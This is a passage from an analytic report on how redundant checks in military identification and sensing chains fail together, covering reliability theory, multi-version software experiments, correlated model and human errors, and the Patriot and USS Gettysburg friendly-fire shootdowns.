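The dependency map can help with this if the assessor reads it upstream. For a check and the component it checks, the assessor lists every sensor, data set, setting and component that each depends on, directly or indirectly. Anything on both lists could make them fail together. Shared assumptions will not appear on the map, so the assessor has to ask the designers what each check takes for granted. These entries are typical:

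| Check | Input it may share | Data or rules it may share | Assumption it may share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sensor | Clock, the ship's own position, or pointing from the first sensor | Labels from one archive | Clutter looks as it did in the test recordings |
| Flight profile | Speed and altitude from the track it checks | Flights recorded in peacetime | Friendly aircraft keep to planned routes |
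| IFF | The track position that ties a reply to an aircraft | Codes that crews must keep current | Friendly transponders work |
| Another platform's track | A copy of the first platform's track | The same software version | Each platform reports what its own sensors found |
| Consistency monitor | The tracks and scores it compares | Thresholds from the same recordings | Components that agree are correct |
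| Operator | A display that already shows the chain's label | Exercises in which the chain worked normally | The label is usually right |

The flight-profile check is less independent than it sounds. It compares an aircraft's speed, altitude and route with those of known friendly or hostile aircraft, but the speed and altitude come from the tracker. If the tracker mixes up the detections of two aircraft, the check will examine a movement that neither aircraft made. IFF is physically separate from the radar echo, but a missing IFF reply does not independently confirm a "hostile" label if the classifier has already used it as evidence.

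Shared gaps in training data are harder to find, because nothing in the chain records what the data left out. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) gives the example of a model that has no training data from below-freezing weather and is inaccurate in those conditions. Two companies could train classifiers on separate archives that both lack cold-weather data. The crew might not see a low confidence score either, since models cannot reliably recognize data unlike their training data. The National Academies also warn that a software update can shift a sensor's data, so one update could degrade every model that uses that sensor.

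### The mathematics of coincident failure

Two checks that share no component can still fail together, because the same aircraft may be difficult for both. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, quantified this effect for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They define the difficulty of an input *x*, written *θ*(*x*), as the proportion of all such programs that would fail on it.

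Suppose an engineer picks two of these programs at random. On a given input, each fails with probability *θ*, and both fail with probability *θ*². Averaging over all the inputs that the programs will meet in use gives

P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = (E[*θ*])² + Var(*θ*)

where E means the average and Var the variance. The squared average is the usual prediction for independent programs. A variance is never negative, so the true figure can only equal or exceed that prediction, and it equals it only if every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee think this unlikely in most applications. They also point out that a low failure rate is not a sign of independence, because what matters is how unevenly the failures fall.

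Their illustration uses two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The probability is higher because both coins are always under the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

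When failures are rare, whether two checks fail independently can make an enormous difference to how often they fail together. Suppose two checks each fail to recognize 1 friendly aircraft in 1,000, in a campaign with 41,000 friendly flights. If they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.001², or one in a million, so the assessor expects about 0.04 joint failures in the campaign. Now suppose instead that all the failures occur among the 1 percent of aircraft in some unusual condition, such as battle damage.

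| Aircraft | Flights | Failure rate of each check | Failures of each check | Joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40,590 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the unusual condition | 410 | 10% | 41 | 4.1 |
| All | 41,000 | 0.1% | 41 | 4.1 |

Each check still fails on 1 aircraft in 1,000, but the expected number of joint failures has risen 100-fold to about 4. The correlation between the two checks' failures is only about 0.1, which many people would call weak and might well dismiss in a test report.

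The worst case is even higher than four, because the formula assumes that the two checks fail independently on aircraft of equal difficulty. If both checks instead receive the same corrupted value, they may fail on the same 41 aircraft.

The formula is also too pessimistic for some pairs, because it describes two programs of the same kind, which find the same inputs difficult. A radar classifier and an IFF interrogator have separate difficulties, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, and the same derivation gives

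P(both fail) = E[*θ*₁] E[*θ*₂] + Cov(*θ*₁, *θ*₂)

The covariance between the two checks' failures is positive if they tend to fail on the same aircraft and negative if each tends to work where the other fails. Suppose the classifier fails only in heavy rain, IFF fails only when a transponder is broken, and no aircraft in the campaign meets both conditions. The two checks then never fail together, which is better than independence. An assessor should therefore prefer a mediocre second check whose weaknesses differ from the first's to an excellent one that shares them.

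Adding more checks of the same kind helps less than designers may expect. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how often a majority vote would fail among programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, with all the failures on about 1 percent of inputs. A vote among five programs would fail about 100 times less often than one program, but a calculation that assumed independent failures predicted an improvement of more than 100,000 times. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, instead of the 5 needed if failures were independent.

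Voting can even make failure more likely on the most difficult inputs. If 60 percent of programs fail on some input, a majority vote among three programs will fail on it 64.8 percent of the time, and a vote among five will fail 68.3 percent of the time. These distributions are illustrative, since in 1985 there was little evidence of how difficulty varies in real software.

### Twenty-seven versions of an anti-missile program

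Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) provided some of that evidence with a problem close to weapon sensing. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program from one specification. Each version checks the positions of radar echoes against 15 conditions, such as whether they fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

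The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Individually, six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1 percent of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

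Poor teaching at one university cannot explain the shared faults in the Knight and Leveson experiment, because they involved programs from both universities. Some programmers made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* adds that many of the faults behind joint failures seemed unrelated and were sometimes in completely different parts of the programs, but the same inputs happened to trigger them. A map of shared components would not have predicted those failures.

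The criticism came mainly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and his former students. They argued that the student programmers in the experiment had worked casually and tested too little, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also cited a NASA experiment in which four universities produced 20 programs using a development method close to the one the critics favored. Its analysts, who included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent.

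Another objection was that the experiment counted programs as failing together even when they gave different wrong answers, a disagreement that a voter would detect. This is fair for a program with 241 outputs, but it matters less for identification, where the answer may be only "friendly" or "hostile" and two wrong checks will agree.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied, and their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Redundancy still helped. The average program failed in 0.07 percent of cases and the average group of three in 0.004 percent, so voting cut failures by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut failures by a factor of more than 600, and the practical danger is in claiming that larger reduction.

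More testing may not close this gap. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. If two teams remove every fault that the same set of recordings reveals, only faults the recordings cannot reveal will remain, and both versions may share them.

### Errors that trained models share

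Neural networks can also fail together because their developers often use the same data and similar designs. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured this effect in a driving simulator by adding either more cameras that fed the same trained model or more models that used the same camera. They counted both missed objects and false detections as errors.

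| Detectors | Objects on which all of them were wrong |
|---|---|
| One model, one camera | 19.4% |
| One model, two cameras | 15.5% |
| One model, five cameras | 9.7% |
| Two different models, one camera | 9.6% |
| Five different models, one camera | 4.4% |

If two detectors were each wrong on 19.4 percent of objects and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 3.8 percent. Even with five different models, the share of objects that all of them got wrong stayed above that. A second model helped much more than a second camera, but the comparison is slightly biased against the second camera because Nagao and Machida scored every camera on the objects visible from the central one, and some of those were partly hidden from the others.

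The choice of model mattered as well. Two small models from the YOLO family were both wrong on 15.6 percent of objects, while FCOS and SSD, which have quite different designs, were both wrong on only 7.1 percent. This supports choosing checks with different designs, but the chain would also need some way to tell which model is right when they disagree. With the first pair of different models in the table, one was right and the other wrong on about 18 percent of objects.

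*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also found only positive correlations between models' errors, including those of image classifiers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they shared a developer or architecture. Using different developers did not guarantee independent errors, however. On one benchmark, two models from different companies with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

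The more accurate language models also had more correlated errors. Radar classifiers are too different from language models for the figures to carry over. But if the pattern holds for sensing, checks will become less independent as developers improve them, and multiplying their failure rates will give a more misleading estimate of how often they fail together.

### Cameras, lidar and radar

Different types of sensor should fail more independently, because rain, darkness and distance affect them differently. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, tested this for cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same road scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 known objects. Their counts can be used to calculate how many objects both detectors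 would miss if they failed independently.

| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed, if independent | Both actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Distant objects are harder for both detectors because they cover few pixels and return few laser pulses. But even among objects at similar distances, both detectors missed the same object more often than they would if their errors were independent. Something else, perhaps size or partial concealment, made the same objects hard for both to detect.

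The second sensor was still useful, since lidar found about 42 percent of the objects that the camera missed, and the camera found about 22 percent of those that lidar missed. The camera was most useful as a check on small objects. It alone found 16.8 percent of traffic cones but only 2.9 percent of trucks. These results depend on the two detectors used, and the misses include objects that a detector found but placed too inaccurately. Cao and colleagues did not measure false detections, compare weather conditions or include radar, so their figures are weak evidence of how often a radar and a camera would both mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile one.

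A recent review classifies radar faults, but no comparable count exists. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) covers faults in cameras, lidar and radar and sorts them by cause. Redundancy works reasonably well for an isolated environmental problem. For example, a radar continues to measure distance when direct sunlight blinds a camera.

Cross-checking works less well for software faults that delay or corrupt data before fusion, and for calibration faults, where each sensor appears healthy but the positions do not line up. The hardest cases combine causes. For example, a small crack in a lens may be harmless until moisture enters it, and the resulting distortion may look like an ordinary feature of the scene. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) sensibly concludes that engineers should judge redundancy by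 the failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors.

### People as a check on models

A human operator may make mistakes on the same inputs as a neural network, even though the two learned differently. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) tested this with photographs of skin lesions in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*. They trained five types of network and found 823 images that all five got wrong. If errors had fallen on images at random, there would usually have been between 0 and 3. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of the 823 images and 80 that every network had got right. Their accuracy was 66.2 percent on the images the networks had got right and 29.6 percent on the others.

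The dermatologists did not know the correct answers, and the networks did not influence them. The photographs were the shared cause, and some were blurred. The two groups of images also contained different mixes of diseases, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the finding suggests that showing an operator the same poor image that misled the classifier is a weak check. A doctor could examine the patient instead, and an operator could ask for a voice report or another sensor's view.

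However, people and models make only some of the same errors. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of image classifiers on distorted pictures, compares their errors using error consistency, which is 0 if two observers agree only as often as chance predicts from their accuracy and 1 if they are right and wrong on the same images. Error consistency between people and models was between 0.15 and 0.45.

If a person and a model are each wrong on 20 percent of images and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 percent. With an error consistency of 0.15, both are wrong on 6.4 percent, and with 0.45, on 11.2 percent. At those levels, the person would correct between 44 and 68 percent of the model's mistakes, instead of 80 percent with independent errors. The check is still well worth having, provided the person judges the image before seeing the model's label.

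### Why a better model can make a vote worse

Sculley and colleagues warned that improving one model in a combination can lower the accuracy of the whole, and an invented example shows how. Three classifiers, A, B and C, label 100 aircraft, and the combination accepts the majority label. Each classifier is wrong on 10 aircraft, but no two are wrong on the same aircraft. Two correct votes therefore outweigh any wrong one, and the combination makes no mistakes.

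The team then retrains C on a larger archive that includes labels from A. C is now wrong on only 6 aircraft, but A is wrong on all 6 as well.

| | Before retraining C | After retraining C |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of C | 90% | 94% |
| Aircraft on which the classifiers disagree | 30 | 20 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 100% | 94% |

C has improved on its own test, and the classifiers disagree less often. Fewer disagreements are not necessarily good news, because in 6 of the 20 that remain, the outvoted classifier is right. To catch shared errors, the assessor has to compare the classifiers' errors aircraft by aircraft after every update. Even a check that the team has not changed needs this comparison, because an update to the component it checks can change which failures the two share.

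### Measuring joint failures

Testing ordinary flights is a poor way to find joint failures. In the example with 41,000 flights, both checks fail together on 1 aircraft in 10,000. In a trial of 3,000 ordinary flights, each check would fail about three times, and the team would have a 74 percent chance of seeing no joint failure. The team might then multiply the two failure rates and report one joint failure in a million. To support that figure directly with 95 percent confidence, it would need about 3 million independent flights without a joint failure.

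In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude more generally that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separate versions fail independently when software must almost never fail. They also find the arguments for assuming independence without experimental evidence too weak.

The assessor can learn much more by deliberately testing in difficult conditions. With 300 flights in the unusual condition, each check would fail about 30 times, and there would be a 95 percent chance of at least one joint failure. To estimate the overall joint failure rate, the assessor then multiplies the joint rate in each condition by how common that condition is, and adds the results. The assessor has to know which conditions are difficult. The upstream lists suggest some, and so do the failures of each check, since the conditions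 in which one check fails should be the first in which to test the other. The estimate will still omit any condition that nobody thought of.

Fault injection, in which testers add a known fault to recorded data, can show whether a shared input defeats a check. Suppose a radar and a camera both track an aircraft flying at 250 meters per second. If the tester delays the radar data by two seconds, the radar position falls 500 meters behind the camera position, and a consistency monitor should raise an alarm. If the tester delays both by two seconds, as a faulty shared clock might, the two positions match but are both 500 meters out of date. The assessor should therefore add each fault to one channel, and then to every channel that the same cause could affect.

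Possenti and colleagues have released a toolkit with 94 such faults, including delays, for cameras, lidar and radar. It treats each sensor's data separately, so testers would have to coordinate faults across sensors themselves. Its severity levels are not calibrated against real damaged sensors. Testers can use it to show that a check fails when a given fault occurs, but not to estimate how often that will happen in service.

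All these methods concern accidental failures, and their results do not apply to an opponent who deliberately tries to mislead several checks at once.

### Which dependencies each check can detect

A check can detect a hidden dependency only if the dependency makes the check's evidence differ from the chain's result. The table applies this condition to the usual checks.

| Check | Hidden dependencies it can detect | Hidden dependencies it usually misses |
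|---|---|---|
| Second sensor of a different type | An update that upsets one sensor's tracker; a false track that feedback keeps alive in one sensor | A wrong shared clock or position; a search that follows the first sensor's false track; labels from one archive |
| Flight profile | A wrong label on an aircraft that is moving normally for its true type | Mixed-up detections in the track; friendly aircraft that damage or weather has forced off their routes |
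| IFF | A wrong "hostile" label from any cause, if a valid reply reaches the right track | Any error about an aircraft that does not reply; a reply tied to the wrong track |
| Another platform's track | A bad update, calibration or feedback loop on one platform, if the other uses its own sensors | Double counting of a returned track; faults in software that both platforms run |
| Consistency monitor | Late or repeated data; sensors that drift apart; labels that keep changing; a threat probability that rises without new evidence | Any error on which all its inputs agree |
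| Operator | A result that conflicts with a flight schedule, a voice report or something visible outside | Anything the display leaves out; images that are difficult for people and models alike |

The IFF entry is the most valuable because a valid reply does not depend on the radar classifier's training data, thresholds or software version. IFF replies can therefore expose an entangled update that nobody knew about, but only for aircraft that reply.

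Different types of fault need different monitors. Possenti and colleagues recommend comparing sensors with each other to find calibration faults, tracking each sensor's health to find hardware and weather problems, and checking timestamps and frame order to find software faults. A single alarm for any disagreement between sensors would miss a frozen radar picture if the aircraft was flying straight toward the radar and its direction barely changed. A timestamp check would find the fault immediately, unless the software put a new time on the old picture.

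None of these checks finds an undeclared consumer directly. When the recalibrated score moved the airliner to the top of the threat list, the sensors, tracks and IFF replies could all have been correct. An operator might have noticed the odd ranking, but would have had no reason to suspect the score. Training-data loops are just as hard to detect from inside the chain, because a second classifier trained on the same distorted records will agree with the first. Finding both problems requires the dependency map, as well as labels from people who have not seen the model's answer.

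## Comparing the method with accident investigations

No public evidence indicates that a classifier trained on data contributed to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 or the 2024 shootdown by the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*. British investigators described the Patriot's test for hostile missiles as criteria programmed into its computer, and US Navy officials blamed faults in *Gettysburg*'s software without mentioning machine learning. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm involving AI, lists one of the Patriot shootdowns, but the article it reprints, The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), does not mention a trained component either.

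An assessor therefore cannot use these cases to test the parts of the method that apply only to trained components, such as the checks on training labels. But in each case, parts of a sensing chain depended on one another in ways the crew did not see, so the assessor can test the rest of the method by asking whether a dependency map, a change test or a joint-failure test would have revealed those dependencies beforehand. This is easier than a real assessment, because anyone who has read an accident report already knows which dependencies mattered.

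### Tornado ZG710, March 2003

Late on March 22, 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait fired at a British Tornado returning to base from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry. The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, was coming straight at them. They fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed.

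The Patriot's computer recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The Tornado matched the flight profile as it began its descent. Its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which gave the aircrew no warning. The fault removed the aircraft's best protection and made it look more like a missile. The RAF board concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the classification and the engagement.

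Reading the dependencies upstream from each check gives this picture:

| Check | What it depended on | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missile classification | Flight profile and IFF result | An ordinary descent met very broad criteria, and no reply came |
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The Tornado's equipment and its power supply | The equipment failed without warning the aircrew |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | Codes loaded at the battery | The battery had no codes loaded |
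| Wider air picture | Voice and data links to headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
| Patriot crew | The symbol, the IFF result and their training | They had learned to trust the system and had about a minute to decide |

The missing communications equipment weakened two of these checks. It left the crew with a narrow view of the airspace, and the board thought it might also have made the Mode 1 codes harder for the battery to obtain. The battery could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. A map of the Patriot alone would not have shown this dependence, because the codes reached its IFF equipment through people and radios outside the weapon.

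The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but the summary does not make clear whether having them would have saved the aircraft. If the failed power supply fed both modes, the Tornado could not have replied in either. An assessor should check for a shared power supply before counting a second IFF mode as a backup.

The crew's own IFF check was also less independent than it looked. They interrogated the track and got no response, but the computer's criteria already included the lack of a response. An operator who saw a missile symbol and then got no IFF reply could easily have treated the missing reply as two separate pieces of evidence.

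Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 successfully before engine start, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft did not report a fault. At the airfield, the lack of a report suggested that the IFF worked. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any interrogation during the mission, and at the Patriot battery the lack of a reply suggested a missile. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended a positive challenge and response after every takeoff, and a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail.

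Testers could have revealed the danger with a simple fault-injection test: flying or simulating a friendly aircraft on the published return procedure with its IFF off, and recording how the Patriot classified it. The Tornado followed that procedure for speed and height. Programmers had based the Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the board thought they should have based them on the known threat from Iraq. Testers would have had to record the classification at the right moment in the descent, because the board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

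The American investigation reached a narrower conclusion. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. This is compatible with the British findings, but anyone relying on it alone would repair the transponder and leave the Patriot's criteria unchanged, so the next IFF failure could have the same result.

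### The F/A-18 near Karbala, April 2003

Eleven days later, on April 2, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq. Accounts agree that the Patriot crews believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile, but they differ on what the radars had detected.

According to Central Command's summary, which The Washington Post reported, a battery identified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and notified a command center, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery detected the aircraft and made the same mistake, for reasons the summary did not explain.

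*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's work on Patriot crews' vigilance after the shootdowns. He writes that investigators later attributed the missile track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's own seeker found White's aircraft instead.

For an assessor, these are different faults. In Central Command's version, the chain gave a real aircraft the wrong label, while in Hawley's it created a track for an object that did not exist. The evidence may not be good enough to choose between them. The Defense Science Board (2005), an independent panel that advises the Pentagon, warned that data on the friendly-fire incidents were often insufficient to determine exact causes. One likely reason is that none of the battalion's data recorders were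 working, as Riggs (2004) found in *Blue On Blue*, a report for the Dallas television station CBS 11.

Riggs was embedded with the battalion before and during the invasion. He saw some of the events he describes but relied largely on unnamed sources for the shootdown.

| Claim about the F/A-18 shootdown | Where it comes from | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Two batteries and a command center all reported a missile | Central Command, through The Washington Post | Official finding |
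| The Patriot classified the target as a ballistic missile | Defense Science Board | Official advisory panel |
| Radar interference produced a false track | Hawley | Army specialist's own account |
| False missile tracks had appeared in Kuwait before the invasion | Riggs | Press report, partly eyewitness |
| A battery in Jordan had the same problem, but nobody told units in Kuwait | Army slides that Riggs quotes | Press report of an internal document |
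| Several radars reported separate tracks and confused the computer | An outside analyst whom Riggs interviewed | Opinion |

The evidence that the false tracks occurred is much stronger than the evidence that overlapping Patriot radars caused them. Hawley attributes the track to interference but does not identify the source of the interference. Neither the Defense Science Board's public summary nor Central Command's summary, as the *Post* reported it, mentions overlapping radars.

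The cross-checks reinforced the misidentification. Central Command found that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that they had all detected the same hostile missile. But the command center was relying at least partly on the battery's report, so its agreement added little evidence. The second battery may have made its own detection, but it used the same type of radar. If both radars were vulnerable to the same interference, or applied the same criteria to the same aircraft, their agreement was weak evidence of a missile. Testers could measure this by exposing two batteries to the same interference and counting how often both report a missile.

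Another battery may have avoided the same mistake by checking the target's flight data. Riggs's sources told him that a battery about 100 miles to the south also saw White's lead F/A-18 change to a missile symbol. Its officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the data, and did not fire. The battery that shot at White could have called up similar data, including whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

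The launch, as Hawley explains it, is the best example of entanglement in the three shootdowns. After the Tornado incident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. When the false missile appeared, an officer at the command center ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

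Central Command says the center ordered the launch. Riggs's sources support Hawley's account of the order, and Central Command may have treated an order that led to automatic firing as an order to fire. If Hawley is right, a safety measure had changed the effect of another control. When the launchers were always ready, the automatic mode determined when they fired, but once they were kept on standby, the order to make them ready caused them to fire.

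A change test would almost certainly have found this. The tester would use a simulator to put the launchers on standby, leave the battery in automatic mode, introduce a false missile track and bring one launcher to ready. The dependency map also needs an entry for launcher status that lists the automatic mode as a user. This entry would be easy to leave out because launcher status is not a sensor output.

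Testing for the false tracks would have been much harder. Riggs watched the manufacturer's trainer explain that he could not make the Patriot reproduce them for training. If they appeared only when many radars operated close together, a test of one battery would have missed them, and the assessor would have needed recordings or a trial with the whole group of radars.

### 41,000 flights and nine missiles

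Rare errors mattered in the war partly because coalition flights far outnumbered missile threats. According to the Defense Science Board, the Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, in a month when coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The board judged eight of the engagements successful and the other probably successful. Hawley reports that 2 of the Patriots' 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

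Both figures are correct, but neither is the error rate an assessor would have had to predict. There were about 60 Patriot units in the theater. If each had seen every flight once, they would have had about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. They fired on two friendly aircraft, so the error rate would be about 1 in 1.2 million. The real number of chances is unknown, though the board also put it in the millions. To show beforehand, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate was below 1 in 1.2 million, testers would have needed about 3.7 million independent trials without an error.

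The totals also suggest how much evidence a missile label needed. Suppose that a missile always matches the flight profile and never answers IFF, while 2 percent of friendly aircraft match the profile and, separately, 2 percent fail to answer. The two percentages are invented, and this is not a reconstruction of the Patriot's software. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a missile by 50:

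| Evidence counted | Odds of a missile | Probability of a missile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 41,000 | 0.02% |
| Flight profile | 450 to 41,000 | 1% |
| Flight profile and missing reply | 22,500 to 41,000 | 35% |
| Flight profile and missing reply, with the reply counted twice | 1,125,000 to 41,000 | 96% |

A track that matches the profile and does not answer an identification query is still more likely to be friendly, unless someone counts the missing reply as evidence twice. The Patriot system misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The starting odds of that kind of missile should have been even lower, because all nine of the missiles were ballistic.

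The Defense Science Board found a similar mismatch between design and conditions. The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1. This resembles the entanglement that a new mix of inputs can cause in a frozen chain. Hawley traces the problem back to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would have been in the way. An engineer told him that the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard.

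Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly during the war. The board called this "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had already shown it, and was puzzled that a robust fix had never received enough support. An assessor who knew those exercise results could not have counted IFF as a reliable check. The board also found that the links between Patriot, radar aircraft and warships, and their ability to match each other's tracks, fell far short of what people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". It recommended fixing Mode 4, giving returning aircraft safe corridors and giving operators more control over the Patriot's major actions. Safe corridors were the most independent of these protections, because they would have worked even for an aircraft whose IFF had failed.

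### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

At about 11:25 p.m. GMT on December 21, 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s that were preparing to land on the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the aircraft for anti-ship missiles from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group that had attacked the strike group earlier that night. One missile hit an aircraft after its crew had ejected, and the other passed just behind the second aircraft. Nobody was seriously hurt.

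The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation report a year later. In its own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), it listed too little joint training, weak backup among the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion across the strike group. It did not mention equipment. However, The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes passages from the report that describe serious faults in the sensing chain. Other accounts of the report add details:

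| Source of information | Its condition that night |
|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent faults, including replies that did not match tracks from the CEC network |
| Link 16 | Down for about three hours that evening, with a further problem in the position reports that aircraft send |
| The ship's main radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the shots |
| E-2D radar aircraft | Problems with its own radar |
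| The ship's operators | Believed that IFF and Link 16 worked and that all friendly aircraft had landed |

The IFF fault is relevant to hidden dependencies because it affected the connection between IFF and CEC, the ships' shared radar network. An IFF reply protects an aircraft only if the ship attaches it to the right track. No published finding connects this fault with the CEC identity feedback loop that Navy testers had listed by 2009.

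*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the Navy report, counts an average of eleven IFF faults a day in the week before the shootdown. Five more occurred in the last five hours, and the crew reset the equipment each time without telling the strike group. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift took over as the jets were returning and did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. Because of the malfunction, the aircraft appeared as unknown, and the operators had no reason to distrust that result.

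A missing reply is much weaker evidence of a missile when the ship's own equipment is faulty. In the invented example above, 2 percent of friendly aircraft fail to answer a working interrogator, so a missing reply multiplies the odds of a missile by 50. If the ship's equipment also loses half of all valid replies, 51 percent of friendly aircraft appear silent, and a missing reply should only about double the odds. Operators who do not know about the fault will overestimate the odds by a factor of about 25.

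The dependency map should therefore list the condition of the IFF equipment as a separate output, with the incoming shift, the captain and the carrier among its users. Testers could then disconnect IFF from CEC in a simulator and compare the display with the one for an aircraft that really did not answer. If the operator cannot tell the two apart, the display needs a warning that IFF is unavailable.

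It is less clear whether the failures had a common cause. The radar and IFF problems look separate, because a helicopter landing reduced the radar's coverage while the IFF trouble was at least partly in the software. But checks that fail often will sometimes fail together even without a common cause. Suppose each of the eleven daily IFF faults lasted half an hour, an invented figure, and Link 16 was down for three hours a day. If the timing were unrelated, both would be out at once for about 40 minutes a day on average. An assessor should therefore measure how long each check is unavailable as well as how often it gives a wrong answer.

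Marine Corps Times reports that the Link 16 outage lasted from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. GMT. It ended more than two hours before the shots, so it cannot explain why the display was wrong at 11:25. The outage may have contributed to the confusion about which aircraft were still flying, as did a change of plan that sent some strike aircraft to defend the ships against drones and missiles.

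At a press briefing, a Navy officer said that the IFF problem was not limited to cruisers. The Navy had found it "across the board", he said, and was "on a path to burn down that technical debt". He seems to have used the term for known software faults that the Navy and its contractors still had to fix, not for the hidden kind that Sculley and colleagues described. This fault may have been hidden at first and known later, since the Navy apparently did not know how widespread it was until after the shootdown. If other ships had the same fault, a track from another ship might also have lacked the IFF reply, which would have made it a poor check on *Gettysburg*'s own track. The Navy said it had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the ships' combat system.

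Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators concluded the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, they concluded that operators across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot.

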